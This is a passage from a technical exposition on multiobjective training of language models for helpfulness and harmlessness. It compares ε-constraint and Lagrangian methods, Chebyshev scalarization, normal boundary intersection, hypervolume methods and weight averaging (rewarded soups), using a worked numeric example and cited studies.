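In the running example, a floor of 3 on harmlessness rules out A, which scores 0. B and C both meet the floor, and the method selects B because it is more helpful. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits the method to Haimes and colleagues, who published it in *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971).

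### Choosing the floor

Setting the floor at the second score of any Pareto-optimal point z selects z, because another option that met that floor and had a higher first score would dominate z. This holds whatever the shape of the front. *A Multiobjective Approach for Sector Duration Optimization in Stereotactic Radiosurgery Treatment Planning* (2021) makes the same point about radiation plans.

When options tie, this method can still return a dominated one. If a response at (4, 5) is also available, it ties with B under a floor of 3. According to *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), which concerns power plant scheduling, a solution is certain to be Pareto optimal if it is unique, but uniqueness can be hard to verify. Another option is to swap the roles of the objectives. Maximising harmlessness with a floor of 4 on helpfulness returns (4, 5) and shows that B is dominated,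 but it requires a second run. Maximising r₁ + ρr₂ with a small positive ρ avoids the second run. As in the augmented Chebyshev version, ρ must not be too large. With only A, B and C available and a floor of 3, C beats B once ρ exceeds 2/3.

Floors above 0 and up to 4 return B, floors above 4 and up to 10 return C, and no response meets a floor above 10. The useful floors therefore lie between the specialists' harmlessness scores. The number of combinations grows quickly with more rewards. For example, trying five floors on each of three rewards while maximising a fourth takes 125 runs.

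### How a Lagrange multiplier brings the failure back

To train with a floor, developers usually turn it into a charge:

r₁ + η(r₂ − ε)

The Lagrange multiplier η is non-negative. Training alternates between improving the model at the current η and updating η, which rises when the model is below the floor and falls when it is above. On a convex front, the developer therefore doesn't have to search over weights. On the quarter circle with a floor of 6, for example, η settles at 0.75 and the model at (8, 6). *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning and lists safety thresholds in language-model alignment among the existing uses of constraints.

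For a fixed η, though, the term ηε is a constant. The model is maximising r₁ + ηr₂, which is a weighted sum with w = (1/(1 + η), η/(1 + η)), so B can't win. With a floor of 3, the totals are:

| η | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

The highest total in each row is an upper bound on the helpfulness of any response that meets the floor, because the extra term is never negative for such a response. (*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) minimises, so there it is a lower bound.) The tightest bound, called the dual value, is 7 here, at η = 1. The best single response that meets the floor has a helpfulness of 4, so the difference, called the duality gap, is 3.

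In training, the gap causes the best response to switch between A and C. When η is below 1, the best response is A, which is 3 points short of the floor, so η rises. When η is above 1, the best response is C, which exceeds the floor by 7 points, so η falls. If each update changes η by 0.1 times the shortfall or excess, training soon enters a cycle of ten rounds in which seven return A and three return C. As the updates shrink, η settles at 1, where A and C tie. The mixture of 70% A and 30% C scores 7 on helpfulness and exactly 3 on harmlessness.

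That mixture is the right answer if the floor applies to an average and the developer can deploy both models. It is 3 points more helpful than B, and allowing mixtures closes the gap. But if every response has to score at least 3 for harmlessness, the mixture fails on 70% of requests. A developer who keeps only the last model from the run gets either A or C.

### Holding a single solution

Augmented Lagrangians add a squared charge, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) explains that researchers proposed them to close the duality gap in non-convex problems. For a floor, one standard form is

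r₁ − [ max(0, η + κ(ε − r₂))² − η² ] / (2κ)

where κ sets the strength of the squared charge. After each round, η becomes max(0, η + κ(ε − r₂)). If η starts at 0, the formula is just r₁ minus κ/2 times the squared shortfall. With a floor of 3 and κ = 2, A gets 10 − 9 = 1, B gets 4 and C gets 0. B wins, and since it meets the floor, η stays at 0 and training stays at B.

This works for any κ above 4/3. At κ = 1, A gets 5.5, so training returns A in the first round, then B three times, then A again.

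*Constrained Optimization to Train Neural Networks on Critical and Under-Represented Classes* (2021) explains that, without η, κ would have to keep growing, and the squared penalty would eventually overwhelm the objective and make training unstable. On the inward-bending curve, with a floor of 2.5 and κ = 4, the squared penalty alone leads to a model at about (2.80, 2.22), where harmlessness is 0.28 below the floor. Raising η to 1.12 brings harmlessness to about 2.53 in the next round, and further updates approach (2.5, 2.5) without any increase in κ.

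The outcome still depends on the starting point. With the same settings, a run that starts beyond t ≈ 0.91 on the curve climbs to A in the first round. Starting near the harmlessness specialist, which already meets the floor, avoids this.

The main practical difficulty is choosing κ. *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) warns that too small a value lets the solution drift outside the constraints, and that κ must balance fast convergence against a well-behaved optimisation problem. *Every Sample Counts* provides some evidence that the extra term is worth adding for language models, as the augmented version outperformed the plain one in its supervised fine-tuning experiments.

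### Normal boundary intersection

Evenly spaced floors can leave wide gaps. On the quarter circle, floors of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 give five models with gaps between 2.5 and 7.1. Das and Dennis (1998), in *Normal-Boundary Intersection*, proposed a method that spaces the models more evenly. For two rewards it has four steps:

1. Train the two specialists and plot their scores, A and C.
2. Choose evenly spaced points p on the straight line from A to C.
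3. Draw a perpendicular to the line through each p, and let n be its direction towards higher rewards.
4. For each p, train a model to get as far as possible along the perpendicular, by maximising t subject to (r₁, r₂) = p + tn.

Five starting points, including the two ends, give gaps of 3.6 to 4.2 between neighbouring points on the quarter circle. The method also works where the front bends inwards, because t can be negative. On the inward-bending curve, the perpendicular through (5, 5) meets the front at (2.5, 2.5).

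With three rewards, the line becomes a triangle between three specialists, and perpendiculars from the triangle can miss parts of the front near its edges. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each point requires solving at least one optimisation problem (*On improving normal boundary intersection method for generation of Pareto frontier*, 2012).

The more serious weakness is that the method searches for boundary points of the attainable set, some of which are dominated. Suppose the developer in the running example also has a response D = (3, 2). The perpendicular through (5.5, 4.5) passes through D and no other response, so the method returns D even though B dominates it. From (7, 3) it returns nothing. In MIT lecture slides, de Weck and Willcox say that the method needs a filter afterwards to remove dominated points if the front has a deep enough dent.

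Shukla (2007), in *On the Normal Boundary Intersection Method for Generation of Efficient Front*, repairs the method by replacing the equation in step 4 with an inequality. The model's scores must now be at least p + tn on every reward, so they no longer have to lie on the perpendicular. With n = (1, 1) and p = (5.5, 4.5), D allows t up to −2.5 and B allows t up to −1.5, so the method selects B. This amounts to Chebyshev scalarization with p in place of the ideal point, and the result may likewise be only weakly Pareto optimal. The developer can also skip some starting points. After finding B from (5.5, 4.5), they don't need to try the points between there and (5, 5), which would also return B.

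Shukla also derives weights for a weighted sum from the solution's Lagrange multipliers and calls the two problems equivalent. The proof shows only that the solution satisfies the first-order conditions for that weighted sum. The point (2.5, 2.5) also satisfies them with equal weights, even though it has the lowest total on its front.

### Exact Pareto Optimal search

Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, extend a method that they introduced in 2020. The developer specifies a ratio between the losses, and the method looks for a Pareto-optimal model with w₁ℓ₁ = w₂ℓ₂. If each loss is the shortfall from the ideal point, Chebyshev scalarization aims for the same place. (Mahapatra and Rajan claim that the Chebyshev method can't explore every trade-off, but the proof for an exactly solved problem shows that it can.) What differs is the training, which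 has two modes:

- In balance mode, each update brings the weighted losses closer to equality, even if one of them has to rise.
- In descent mode, which begins once they are nearly equal, each update tries to lower all the losses together.

Each update combines the losses' gradients, with coefficients between −1 and 1 that the algorithm finds by solving a small quadratic problem. MGDA allows only non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, so a run that starts at the helpfulness specialist cannot give up helpfulness to gain harmlessness.

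Mahapatra and Rajan offer two main versions of balance mode. If the losses are (2, 8) and the developer wants them equal, one version is meant to raise the first loss as fast as it lowers the second, which is the shortest path to equality. Mahapatra and Rajan recommend this version for random starting points, but it can get stuck at a Pareto-optimal model with the wrong ratio. The other version is meant to raise the first loss four times as fast as it lowers the second. It takes a longer path but can move along the front, so they use it when the run starts from a Pareto-optimal model.

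As with MGDA, the guarantee covers only local Pareto optimality. An exact ratio may also be unattainable. For example, most ratios are unattainable when the only options are A, B and C.

### Improving a whole set of models

Hypervolume methods train several models together to maximise their joint hypervolume. With a reference point of (−1, −1), A and C dominate an area of 21, and adding B raises it to 37. Any new Pareto-optimal point that beats the reference point on both rewards adds some area, supported or not. But the developer can't request a particular trade-off, and with only a few models, the method puts them where they add the most area.

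Tran, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions*, describe an earlier method of this kind, Multi-Sample Hypernetwork, in which one network generates the parameters of others. They note that it had no convergence proof. Their own coverage theorems assume convex objectives, so they leave open whether non-convex fronts can be covered. Dinh and Huynh (2026), in *GaussianPSL*, show that gradient methods can also fail when the front has two separate pieces. If every model starts near one piece, training may never find the other.

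Evolutionary search can jump between such pieces because it doesn't follow gradients. It keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies, and selects the ones that are undominated and well spread out. Shukla and Deb (2005) point out in *On Finding Multiple Pareto-Optimal Solutions Using Classical and Evolutionary Generating Methods* that a single run can produce many Pareto-optimal solutions. But Tran and colleagues note that these algorithms often struggle with large problems, and a language model has billions of parameters.

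Prompts are a more manageable target. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. In each of eight rounds, language models rewrote four prompts into up to 48 candidates, and the system tested eight of them and kept four. On six benchmarks, the final prompts covered both the accurate and the short ends of the trade-off, while a weighted-sum version stayed in a narrower region. But the weighted-sum version kept the four prompts with the highest total at one fixed weight, so its prompts would tend to crowd together even on a convex front, and the result isn't evidence of a non-convex one.

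### Comparison of the methods

The table assumes that the developer wants single models and not mixtures.

| Method | What the developer specifies | Unsupported points reachable? | Cost per point | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev scalarization | Weights and an ideal point | Yes | One run | Slow training where the shortfalls are equal |
| ε-constraint, plain multiplier | A floor for each other reward | No | One run with multiplier updates | Switching between distant models |
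| ε-constraint, augmented Lagrangian | The floors and κ | Yes, if κ is large enough | One run with multiplier updates | Missed floor if κ is too small, instability if too large |
| Normal boundary intersection | Starting points between the specialists | Yes | One constrained run, after training the specialists | Dominated points |
| Exact Pareto Optimal search | A ratio between losses | Yes, if a model has that ratio | One run with a gradient per objective at each update | Stopping at a local optimum |
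| Hypervolume maximisation | A reference point and the number of models | Yes | A share of one joint run | No control over which trade-offs appear |
| Evolutionary search | Population size and how to alter candidates | Yes | A share of many evaluations | Too many evaluations for a large network |

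## Training language models on non-linear combinations of rewards

A developer who wants to train a language model with Chebyshev scalarization has to decide where to take the maximum. They can average each reward over all of the model's responses and minimise the larger of the two average shortfalls. Or they can take the larger shortfall of each response and minimise the average of those. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, but the Chebyshev formula does not. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of 1, the two versions rank the policies in the running example differently:

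| Policy | Average rewards | Larger shortfall of the averages | Average of each response's larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | (4, 4) | 6 | 6 |
| Fair coin between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 10 |

The coin scores higher than B under the average version and lower under the per-response version. As with SER and ESR, the right version depends on whether good averages are enough or each response has to be acceptable.

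The per-response version is easier to train because it turns the two scores of a response into one number, here −10 for A and C and −6 for B, which any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use as the reward. With a KL penalty, though, the size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because doubling both weights has the same effect as halving β. With a uniform reference model and β = 2, the best policy returns B 58% of the time if both weights are 0.5 and 79% of the time if both are 1. Under the equally weighted sum, the best policy returned B only 23% of the time.

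### How the weights change during training

The average version works like a weighted sum whose weights keep changing. Let Rᵢ be the policy's average for reward i, and let sᵢ = wᵢ(uᵢ − Rᵢ) be its weighted shortfall. The gradient of the smoothed objective τ log Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) is

− Σ cᵢ ∇Rᵢ, where cᵢ = wᵢ · exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Each update therefore moves the model in the same direction as an update on the weighted sum c₁r₁ + c₂r₂. It also changes the averages, which changes c₁ and c₂ for the next update. With the plain maximum, all the weight goes to whichever objective is further behind.

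Suppose the policy returns A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time. Its average rewards are (7, 3) and its shortfalls are 3 and 7. With τ = 1 and both weights at 1, c is about (0.02, 0.98), so the combined rewards are 0.2 for A, 4 for B and 9.8 for C. Training makes C more likely until the averages reach (5, 5), where the combined rewards are 5, 4 and 5. B never has the highest combined reward, because it doesn't maximize any weighted sum.

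*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) considers a related objective, the smallest expected reward minus a KL penalty. The smallest reward is written as a weighted sum of the expected rewards, using the weights that make the sum smallest, and the policy maximises that sum minus the penalty. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, maximising over policies and minimising over weights can be done in either order. The solution therefore also maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights, minus the penalty, and a developer who knew those weights could have used them from the start.

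The paper also offers a shortcut, based on the incorrect claim that these weights always fall on a single reward. In the running example with a uniform reference and β = 2, the best penalised total is smallest when the weights are equal, at 4.72, compared with 7.91 when all the weight is on one reward. The shortcut would return a specialist with penalised scores of 7.91 and −1.49, even though another policy scores 4.72 on both.

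The average version can reach an unsupported point if the network can't randomise. The earlier network with a single adjustable parameter would end at B, because it can't use a coin toss to do better.

### Max-min objectives and the zero of a reward scale

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) maximises the smallest expected reward across groups of users, again with a KL penalty. This is Chebyshev scalarization of the groups' expected rewards, with equal weights and the same ideal score for every group. It produces only one model, so it doesn't test whether a range of models covers the whole Pareto front.

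Taking the minimum of raw rewards is risky because the zero point of each reward model is arbitrary. In the senator example, the response with the address scored (9.63, −30.25) and the refusal scored (−0.46, 15.13), so the refusal has the higher minimum. If the harmlessness model gave every response 50 points more, it would fit the same human preferences equally well, but the response with the address would have the higher minimum.

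Zhong and colleagues prove that the best policy under a weighted sum stays the same even if each reward model adds a different constant for every prompt. In Chebyshev scalarization, moving the ideal point can cancel one constant per reward, but a single ideal point can't cancel constants that vary between prompts. Pairwise training compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't rule out such variation.

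Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, fix the zero by assuming that every reward has the same known average under some base policy. They then combine non-negative rewards with the formula

(Σ wᵢ rᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

Setting p = 1 gives a weighted sum, and p = −∞ gives the smallest reward. Instead of optimising this formula directly, the method defines a target set of reward vectors for which the formula's value is at least c, and trains the model to bring its average rewards (net of the KL penalty) as close to that set as possible.

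The problem then breaks into a series of weighted sums. Suppose the target is at least 5 on both rewards, and the model averages 7 on the first and 3 on the second, harmlessness. The nearest point that meets the target is (7, 5), so the next sum puts all its weight on harmlessness. Once the developer has the specialists, this process needs no further training, because the geometric average of their probabilities gives the best policy for each weighted sum.

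The target set also changes the criterion. Applied to single responses with p = −∞, the formula gives 0 for A and C and 4 for B, so it selects B. Applied to averages, the fair coin meets the target of 5 on both rewards, while B falls short. Xiong and Singh describe their version as an alternative measure of performance, and it isn't interchangeable with the single-response version for a developer who needs every response to be acceptable.

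### GraphAllocBench

Researchers have tested non-linear objectives in smaller problems whose fronts have known non-convex regions. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 19 problems in which a policy allocates a city's resources. At each step, the policy adds or removes one unit of production or does nothing, and the objectives are functions of what the city produces. A single network takes the preference weights as an input and covers all the trade-offs.

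They trained their own policy on the smoothed Chebyshev objective, with random weights for each run. Because the true ideal point is unknown, they used the best value the policy had found so far on each objective. This makes training less stable at first, since the target moves whenever the policy finds a better value.

The paper describes weighted sums as ineffective on non-convex fronts, so it also tests the plain Chebyshev formula and one other alternative. Smoothed Chebyshev gave the most robust hypervolume when the front was highly non-convex, but the size of the advantage is unknown because the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

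The evaluation runs each policy deterministically, so a policy can't fill in the non-convex regions of the front by choosing between options at random. These regions can be deep, as in 1c, one of the hardest problems. According to the problem's published formulas, a city that makes none of the first product scores about (19.1, 0) if it makes none of the second, (0.9, 1.0) if it makes six units of the second, and (0.1, 4.4) if it makes eight and has the resources for that many. The score for six units is far below the line between the other two.

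The smoothed objective did not solve these problems. The policy achieved 1.000 of the best possible hypervolume on the baseline problem, whose front is convex, but only 0.282 ± 0.213 on 1c and 0.295 ± 0.083 on another non-convex problem. On 1c, many of its solutions used up resources on the second product but made too little of it to earn any reward. Jiang, Wang and colleagues' policy had the highest average of the four they compared on both non-convex problems, but the four use different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scalarization. Hypervolume alone also doesn't show whether a policy reached an unsupported point.

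### Panacea

*Panacea*, from 2024, is the most direct comparison of the two objectives in a language model. It builds on low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For each parameter matrix, the reward weights enter as multipliers:

W = W₀ + S + s · (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂)

W₀ is the frozen matrix, S is a trained part that all trade-offs share, and M₁ and M₂ are trained parts for the two objectives. The scale s is also trained, separately for each matrix. When Zhong and colleagues fixed s in advance, at values from 1 down to 10⁻⁵, the fronts were much worse.

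Since w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, changing them moves the parameters along a straight line, as averaging two specialists does. But *Panacea* draws random weights at each training step, so it trains models all along the line.

Zhong and colleagues compared the weighted sum with the Chebyshev formula using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They applied the formula to average losses, so their comparison tests the average version. They measured how often each model ranked pairs of responses correctly for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and computed the hypervolume of these accuracies.

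| Starting model | Rewarded soups | *Panacea*, weighted sum | *Panacea*, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, 7 billion parameters | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.334 |

The Chebyshev version did slightly worse than the weighted sum on both models. On LLaMA-1 it also did worse than rewarded soups, although Zhong and colleagues say *Panacea* always obtained better fronts. Its solutions were also less evenly spread than the weighted sum's, with a mean squared gap between neighbours of 0.95 against 0.30 on LLaMA-1 and 0.53 against 0.36 on LLaMA-2.

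The choice of ideal point may explain part of the uneven spread. Zhong and colleagues used a loss of zero, which no model can reach when people disagree about the pairs. For example, if the attainable average losses ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, only weights between about 0.38 and 0.62 would select a model between the two ends of the front. Just three of eleven evenly spaced weights would fall in that range.

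For reinforcement learning, Zhong and colleagues wrote the formula for each response, the version that could select B. But they found it less suitable because the maximum reward is hard to determine, and they report only weighted-sum results. *Panacea*'s hypervolume was 915 on LLaMA-1, compared with 517 for rewarded soups, and 840 compared with 519 on LLaMA-2. On LLaMA-1, *Panacea* also produced a better front than eleven models trained separately on weighted sums. *Panacea* maximised weighted sums too, so this gain can't come from a better objective. Zhong and colleagues suggest that training on many trade-offs at once helped with each of them.

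### When a better front means better optimisation

If a new model beats a weighted-sum model on both rewards, its weighted total is higher for every choice of weights, so the weighted-sum run had not found the best model for its own objective. This result shows that the new method optimises better, but not that it reaches unsupported points. To show that it reaches an unsupported point, the method has to produce an undominated model that lies below the line between two other attainable models.

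*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that one objective's gradient may point against another's. Its method, RACO, starts each update from the gradient of a weighted sum of DPO losses. It then looks within a set distance of that gradient for the direction that most helps whichever objective would improve least. In early tests this correction tended to favour the objective with the smaller weight, so the final method caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it.

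One test of RACO used summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the 92,858 training examples, the better summary was also the longer one. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO's Pareto front was outside those of plain weighted DPO and AMoPO, another method that trains on several preference losses. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO improved both quality and brevity on the Llama model.

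The results on helpfulness and harmlessness were less uniform. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those of the two baselines on four models. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the time in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won slightly less than 50% of the time in three of the eight.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the weighted loss. RACO therefore targets the same models as plain weighted DPO, and better training is the best explanation for its better fronts. That improvement would be a reason to use RACO even on a convex front.

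*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) makes the idea behind MGDA practical for models with billions of parameters by computing the mix of gradients with a closed-form solution. The method is guaranteed to converge to a Pareto stationary point. Such a point can be supported, unsupported or even dominated, so we can't tell from the guarantee which trade-offs the method reaches.

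### Hypervolume objectives

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, trained several policies together, by default five. The policies share most of one network and each has its own output layer. For each reward, a policy's score is the average over a fixed dataset of

r(x, y) · log π(y | x)

so it scores well by giving high probability to responses with high rewards. Training maximises the joint hypervolume of the policies' scores, which pushes them apart because overlapping areas count only once.

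Mukherjee and colleagues report a better front than two baselines, one of which optimised weighted sums of the same scores at a limited number of weights. They point out that randomly chosen weights can be similar by chance, and that different weights can lead to similar models. Better spacing along the front could therefore explain the improvement, even if their method found no unsupported points.

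The front may not have had any non-convex regions. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so a mixture of two policies scores at least the average of their scores on every objective. The front is therefore convex unless the network cannot match such mixtures.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses hypervolume differently, adjusting the reward according to how much the current checkpoint adds to the front. The rewards were for accuracy, brevity and clear reasoning steps. At first, checkpoints that added nothing received no reward, which made the responses longer and less accurate, so the researchers set a minimum of 0.5.

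With one of the training algorithms, runs with identical settings converged at very different speeds. The researchers repeated each of those runs three times, for both the baselines and their own method, and reported the fastest. A developer who trains each model once can expect more variation than those results show, which makes it harder to tell whether a dent in the Pareto front is real or due to a run that converged slowly.

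## Why averaging weights does not average behaviour

Rewarded soups, which average the weights of specialist models, need only one training run per reward. Rame and colleagues fine-tune every specialist from the same pre-trained model, then try several sets of non-negative coefficients λ that add up to 1. They keep the set that scores best on validation prompts for the trade-off the user wants. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single specialist.

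The formula averages parameters, and behaviour depends on them nonlinearly, so λ = 0.75 does not necessarily give a model that behaves three quarters like the helpfulness specialist.

Rame and colleagues print eleven summaries of one news story, about mobs in Malawi killing people they took for vampires. The summaries come from weight averages of two LLaMA-7B models, one trained for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the article. All eleven read as ordinary English, but their content doesn't change steadily as the weight on faithfulness increases. The summaries at 0% and 10% are almost identical. Those at 20%, 30% and 40% give a death toll of nine, which appears in neither original model's summary. The 50% summary omits the toll and describes the mobs as also arresting their suspects. At 100%, the summary is one vague sentence about violence, panic and death.

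### From λ to a reward

The parameters change in exact proportion to λ. This proportionality can already fail at the logits, the raw scores that the network gives each possible next token, because parameters in different layers multiply each other. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a and then by b. Specialists with (a, b) = (1, 3) and (3, 1) both triple the input, but their average, (2, 2), quadruples it.

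Real networks show such interactions too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version first reasons at length. In one test they averaged only some of the 36 layers, with 80% of the weight on Thinking, and left the rest as in Instruct. On competition mathematics, 11% of responses contained explicit reasoning when they averaged only the middle third of the layers, and 31% did when they averaged only the last third. When they averaged both thirds, 100% did, far more than the sum of the two separate effects.

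The network then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the first token's logit is 4 higher than the second's in one specialist and 4 lower in the other. A quarter of the way from the former specialist to the latter, the first token's logit is 2 higher and its probability has fallen from 98% to 88%. Interpolating linearly between the two specialists' probabilities would give 74%.

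Small changes in token probabilities are magnified over a long response. If a stray marker has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each position, 37% of 1,000-token responses are free of it. At 0.5% per position, fewer than 1% are. If the system always picks the most probable token, the output switches abruptly when a different token becomes the most probable.

The average reward is linear in the probabilities of complete responses, so the last step, from those probabilities to the average reward, adds no further nonlinearity. Other measures can add some, such as the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts.

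### The curvature term

A short calculation shows how far an averaged model departs from the straight line. Let f(θ) be any smooth measure of a model with parameters θ, such as its average helpfulness. Write Δ = θ₁ − θ₂ for the difference between the specialists. Let g be the gradient of f at the averaged model θ(λ), and H its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The first specialist is (1 − λ)Δ away from the averaged model and the second is −λΔ away, so to second order

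f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ(λ)) + (1 − λ) gᵀΔ + ½(1 − λ)² ΔᵀHΔ

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ(λ)) − λ gᵀΔ + ½λ² ΔᵀHΔ

Multiply the first line by λ and the second by 1 − λ, then add them. The gradient terms cancel, and the curvature terms combine into ½λ(1 − λ) ΔᵀHΔ. Rearranging gives

f(θ(λ)) ≈ λf(θ₁) + (1 − λ)f(θ₂) − ½λ(1 − λ) ΔᵀHΔ

The last term is the difference between the averaged model's score and the average of the specialists' scores. If f bends downwards between the specialists, as it does around a peak, ΔᵀHΔ is negative and the averaged model scores higher than that average; if f bends upwards, the averaged model scores lower. In the toy network, f = ab, Δ = (−2, 2) and ΔᵀHΔ = −8. At λ = 0.5 the last term adds exactly 1 to the average score of 3, giving the averaged model's score of 4.

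### What a shared start provides

The correction grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. That distance is usually small, because fine-tuning moves a pre-trained model only a little and any change that both specialists learn cancels out of Δ. Rame and colleagues apply the same kind of expansion to a network's outputs and show that averaging parameters matches averaging outputs, up to an error on the order of the squared distance. In their image-captioning tests, averaging the outputs worked better, but it requires running both networks.

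Networks trained from scratch lack this protection. Two such networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so averaging their weights can combine unrelated units. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes an algorithm that first aligns such networks in a common parameter space. Specialists that start from the same weights mostly keep each unit in its original role.

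More training can weaken the protection. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that averaged models first improve and then deteriorate as the specialists train for longer, and derived a penalty that grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. Their experiments covered only image classifiers. Rame and colleagues doubled the training of their news summarisers and captioning models, and the averaged models still performed well, but doubling may not be enough to reach the decline. They did see worse results when the rewards conflicted, and suggest that such rewards drive the specialists further apart.

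Distance alone is a poor predictor of whether an average will collapse, though. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the parameter difference between Qwen3's Instruct and Thinking versions relative to the size of the Instruct parameters. It was 7.9% for the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% for a 30-billion-parameter pair, compared with 0.55% and 0.64% for two pairs that others had merged successfully. With equal curvature, the correction for the 4-billion pair would be about 200 times that of the closest pair, yet no average on the straight line between the Instruct and Thinking parameters collapsed.

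But when Lan and colleagues moved models off the line by deleting a random half of the differences and doubling the rest, the models lost nearly all ability to use language. The deletion moves a model as far from its target as the two versions are from each other, but in a random direction. So the region around these models is fairly flat along the line that joins them, but not in general.

### Linear mode connectivity

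Linear mode connectivity is the property that makes averaging safe to try. It originally referred to one measure of performance, and Rame and colleagues extend it to several rewards. It holds if, for every reward rᵢ and every λ between 0 and 1,

rᵢ(θ(λ)) ≥ λ rᵢ(θ₁) + (1 − λ) rᵢ(θ₂)

Rame and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. Their experiments mostly support it, but they acknowledge that it has no full theoretical guarantee.

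Under the inequality, the averaged model scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores on each reward. Equal steps in λ may still produce unequal changes in behaviour, and a better model than the averaged one may exist. For example, if the specialists score (9, 1) and (1, 9), the averaged model at λ = 0.5 could score either (5, 5) or (8, 8) and satisfy the inequality. The inequality also covers only the rewards the developer measured, so formatting or truthfulness could still get worse as λ changes.

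Some papers use a weaker condition. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that an average of an Instruct and a Thinking model has a loss no higher than the worse of the two, plus a margin. This guarantees very little for two specialists with opposite strengths. In the running example, a model at (0.25, 0.25) would satisfy the condition on both rewards, because the worse specialist on each reward scores 0.25.

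### Averaging logits gives a geometric mean

Suppose the curvature problem disappears and the logits are exactly linear in λ. To keep the algebra simple, let the network give one logit z(y) to each complete response. The averaged model's probabilities are then proportional to

exp( λz₁(y) + (1 − λ)z₂(y) ) = exp(z₁(y))^λ · exp(z₂(y))^(1−λ)

so that, after rescaling,

π_λ(y) = π₁(y)^λ · π₂(y)^(1−λ) / Z_λ

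This is a normalised geometric mean of the two policies, not the ordinary mean that a coin toss between them would give.

The geometric mean favours responses that both specialists sometimes return. This is why, in the running example with β = 2, B's share is 23% at λ = 0.5 but only 5% in each specialist. The geometric mean also nearly rules out any response that either specialist almost never returns. Suppose one specialist returns a response 90% of the time and the other returns it once in a million times. Choosing between the specialists with a fair coin flip would return it 45% of the time, but the geometric mean gives it a weight of only about 0.001 before rescaling.

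A language model produces logits for each token, so the geometric mean applies to each token's distribution and not to the whole response. Suppose both specialists open with "Sure" half of the time and "Sorry" the other half. After "Sorry" they continue identically. After "Sure", one picks continuation X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and the other does the reverse. Taking the geometric mean token by token at λ = 0.5 keeps "Sure" at 50%. Taking it over complete responses would lower "Sure" to 37.5%, because the specialists disagree about what follows it.

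### How fast the rewards change

For KL-penalised specialists with the same β, this geometric mean is the optimum for the reward weights w = λ, as shown earlier. That gives an exact formula for the effect of a small change in λ. The logarithm of the optimum is

log π_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + (λr₁(y) + (1 − λ)r₂(y))/β − log Z_λ

Differentiating with respect to λ gives (r₁ − r₂)/β for the middle term, and the last term subtracts the average of that quantity over the model's responses. The probability of y therefore changes at the rate

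π_λ(y) · [ (r₁ − r₂) − E(r₁ − r₂) ] / β

Multiplying by r₁(y) and adding up over all responses gives

dE[r₁]/dλ = Cov(r₁, r₁ − r₂) / β

Like the speed along the front that SURF corrects for, the slope is greatest where the model is divided between the two kinds of response. The table shows this for the running example with β = 2. The last column shows what the developer would get if rewards changed linearly with λ.

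| λ | Rewards of the geometric mean | Slope of helpfulness | Rewards on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9.65, 0.25) | 1.9 | (9.65, 0.25) |
| 0.9 | (9.39, 0.46) | 3.6 | (8.71, 1.19) |
| 0.75 | (8.52, 1.21) | 8.7 | (7.30, 2.60) |
| 0.6 | (6.61, 2.97) | 16.8 | (5.89, 4.01) |
| 0.5 | (4.77, 4.77) | 19.2 | (4.95, 4.95) |

Moving a quarter of the weight to the harmlessness specialist covers only about a tenth of the distance to its harmlessness score. A developer who wanted a harmlessness score of 2.60 would need λ ≈ 0.62, not 0.75.

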